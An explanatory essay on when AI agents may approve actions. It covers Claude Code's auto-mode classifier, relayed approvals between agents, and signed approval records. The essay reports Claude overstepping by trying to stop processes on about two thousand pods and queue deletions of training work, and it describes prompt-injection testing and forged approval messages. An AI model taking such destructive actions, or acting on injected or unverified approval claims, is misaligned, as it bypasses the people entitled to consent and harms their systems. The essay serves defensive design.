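The argument for using a model is that it catches more than a person would and does not get tired. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person who had already approved dozens of routine commands could easily have missed them.

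Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had little left to block in this test. Researchers have since published ways around the classifier, including one that Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

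The argument against letting a model approve actions is that an approver both judges whether an action is acceptable and consents to it on behalf of whoever is entitled to decide. A model may well judge better than a tired person, but accuracy does not give it the right to consent. If a model correctly predicted a company controller's payment decisions 99 times out of 100, it would still not be the controller, and the hundredth payment would go out without the agreement of anyone entitled to spend the company's money.

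This matters in practice because when auto mode's classifier missed an overreaching action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Models have the advantage in recognising danger, but an approval exists to settle whether someone with the right to decide has actually done so.

Refusing takes much less authority than permitting. If a model blocks a payment, the money stays where it is, and the controller can investigate and pay the bill by hand. A company can therefore let a model veto actions without deciding whether it is entitled to approve them. Anthropic's design for Claude Code follows the same logic. If the classifier keeps blocking actions and no user is present to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

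An owner can also decide to rely on a model's judgement. Finance could write a rule that lets the agent pay a supplier's bill under $2,000 if a model finds that the bill matches the purchase order and the delivery record. Finance would then have consented in advance, with the model's finding as one of the conditions. It would also have accepted the risk that the model makes a mistake, and could change the rule. This standing authority extends only as far as Finance's own rights over the money.

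A programmer who turns on auto mode makes a similar decision about her own files. She can't make it for a colleague's branch or the company's production database, because she could not have approved those changes alone. If auto mode is the default, it is less clear that she has decided anything. Anthropic shows a notice to Claude Code users who have never chosen a mode, and they can switch back. A notice is probably enough when only the user's own work is at risk. For shared systems, the company has to decide, and Anthropic gave enterprise administrators time to review the change before it became their default.

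Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. It acknowledged earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, though the tester study suggests that few people stay that careful for long. A company that wants careful human approval of its most serious actions has to keep the number of requests low enough for people to read them.

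### When an agent reports that somebody approved

Suppose Omar's agent sends the payments agent this message: "The controller has approved the $6,200 payment." The message is evidence of her approval, but not the approval itself, which depends on what she did. She may have approved a different bill or a different amount, such as $2,600, or only said that a draft looked fine. She may have approved the payment yesterday and withdrawn her approval this morning. Omar's agent could also have read a supplier's email that claimed she had approved it.

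If the payments agent pays because of the message, it in effect lets Omar's agent approve the payment. This fails the first two conditions, because Omar's agent has no right to approve payments and is one of the parties the approval is meant to check. An agent that trusted such messages would make the few payments the rule exists to stop, even if the messages were right nearly every time.

If the company keeps a record of approvals that agents can read but not write to, the payments agent looks up the controller's decision there and treats the message only as a reason to check. If there is no such record, the agent can ask the controller directly.

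Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists a model's principals as Anthropic, the *operators* who build products with it, and the users. The model should treat everything else as information, even when it contains instructions. This includes documents, tool results and messages from agents that are not its principals. If a sub-agent tells an orchestrator that the controller has approved a payment, the orchestrator should therefore treat the message as a report of an approval rather than as the approval itself.

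The guidance gives less protection in the other direction. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, so a sub-agent receives "the controller has approved this" from one of its principals. Under the guidance, if a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator or Anthropic, the model should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator's unverified claim that the controller has approved something should carry no more authority than the orchestrator itself has.

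Anthropic adds that a model can be less wary of unverified instructions to be more cautious. The same rule makes sense for relayed approvals. The payments agent could stop a payment after an unconfirmed message that the controller had cancelled it, because waiting while someone checks does little harm. It should ask for better proof before acting on a message that she had approved a payment. Anthropic also does not let operators give users more trust than the operators have, so nobody can pass on approval authority they don't have.

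OpenAI takes a similar position in its *Model Spec*, the corresponding document for its models. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, though a developer or user can delegate some to them. OpenAI also wants an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user, and that scope can include when to stop and ask for approval.

Both documents describe how a model should behave, but they cannot guarantee that it will. A payment system that requires the controller's approval should therefore reject any call that lacks it, even if the agent is highly confident that she agreed.

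An agent can also ask for approval too often. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the ways a model can be unhelpful. Anthropic also asks the model to raise concerns before starting a task, since abandoning it halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never beginning. An agent that needs the controller's approval for the last of five steps should therefore request it before the first, as long as it already knows the details she has to approve.

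### Binding an approval to exact details

European payment rules show how to limit an approval to a single act. Under technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2017, when a customer approves an online payment, the bank must show them the amount and the payee and produce an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code no longer works. The standards call this *dynamic linking*.

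Dana's company could apply the same method to Omar's $6,200 payment:

1. Omar's agent submits the proposed payment as a form with fixed fields: the operation, the invoice, the supplier's bank account, the amount and the requester.
2. An approval system that no agent controls reads the fields and displays them to the controller.
3. If she approves, the system adds an expiry time and a number that it will never use again, and signs the whole record.
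4. The payments agent sends the signed record to the accounting system along with its call.
5. The accounting system compares the record with the call and checks that it has not expired and that nobody has used it before. It then makes the payment and marks the record as used.

Write *x* for the list of approved details and *s* for the signature on them, so that

*s* = Sign(*k*, *x*)

where *k* is the approval system's private key. When the call arrives, the accounting system builds its own list, *y*, from what the call would actually do and from the record's expiry time and number. It accepts the call only if *s* is a valid signature for *y*. If an agent has changed the amount to $6,300 or replaced the bank account, *y* differs from *x* and the check fails.

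An approval in a record like this can pass through any number of agents, because none of them can alter it without breaking the signature. The accounting system therefore does not have to trust any of them. The single-refund token for invoice 4417 worked the same way, but carried Dana's request instead of the controller's decision.

The signature proves that someone using the controller's login approved these details, but not that she read them. If she clicks through the screen, as most of Anthropic's testers did, the company will have a record of an approval even though she didn't check the details. The screen also has to show the same fields that the system signs. In the tester study, the research software changed the text of a prompt but left the real action harmless. If the agent writes the description, an attacker could do the reverse and show a harmless description above a harmful action.

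An approval can name a specific action and still leave part of it open to change. If a programmer approves the command "run cleanup.sh", she has approved only a file name, and the agent could change the file's contents before running it. The approval system can prevent this by including in the approval a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if the contents do. Anthropic takes a related approach in auto mode, where the classifier judges the contents of a script the agent has written as well as the command that starts it. For Omar's payment, the record has to contain the bank account number as well as the supplier's name, because someone could change the account on file after the controller has approved the payment.

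Sometimes nobody knows the exact details in advance, such as a hotel guest's final bill at check-in. For card payments of this kind, the European standards tie the code to the maximum amount the customer has agreed to let the bank block. An agent buying supplies could work under a similar limit, though the controller would then be approving every purchase up to that amount.

The standards also allow one approval for a batch of payments, with a code specific to the total and the payees, so the controller wouldn't have to approve forty supplier payments one at a time. But if the code covered only the total and the payees, an agent could swap the amounts for two suppliers without invalidating it. Finance could require the signed record to include each amount, which would expose a swap made after the approval. If the agent had made the mistake before the approval, the controller would have to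 notice it herself among the forty payments.
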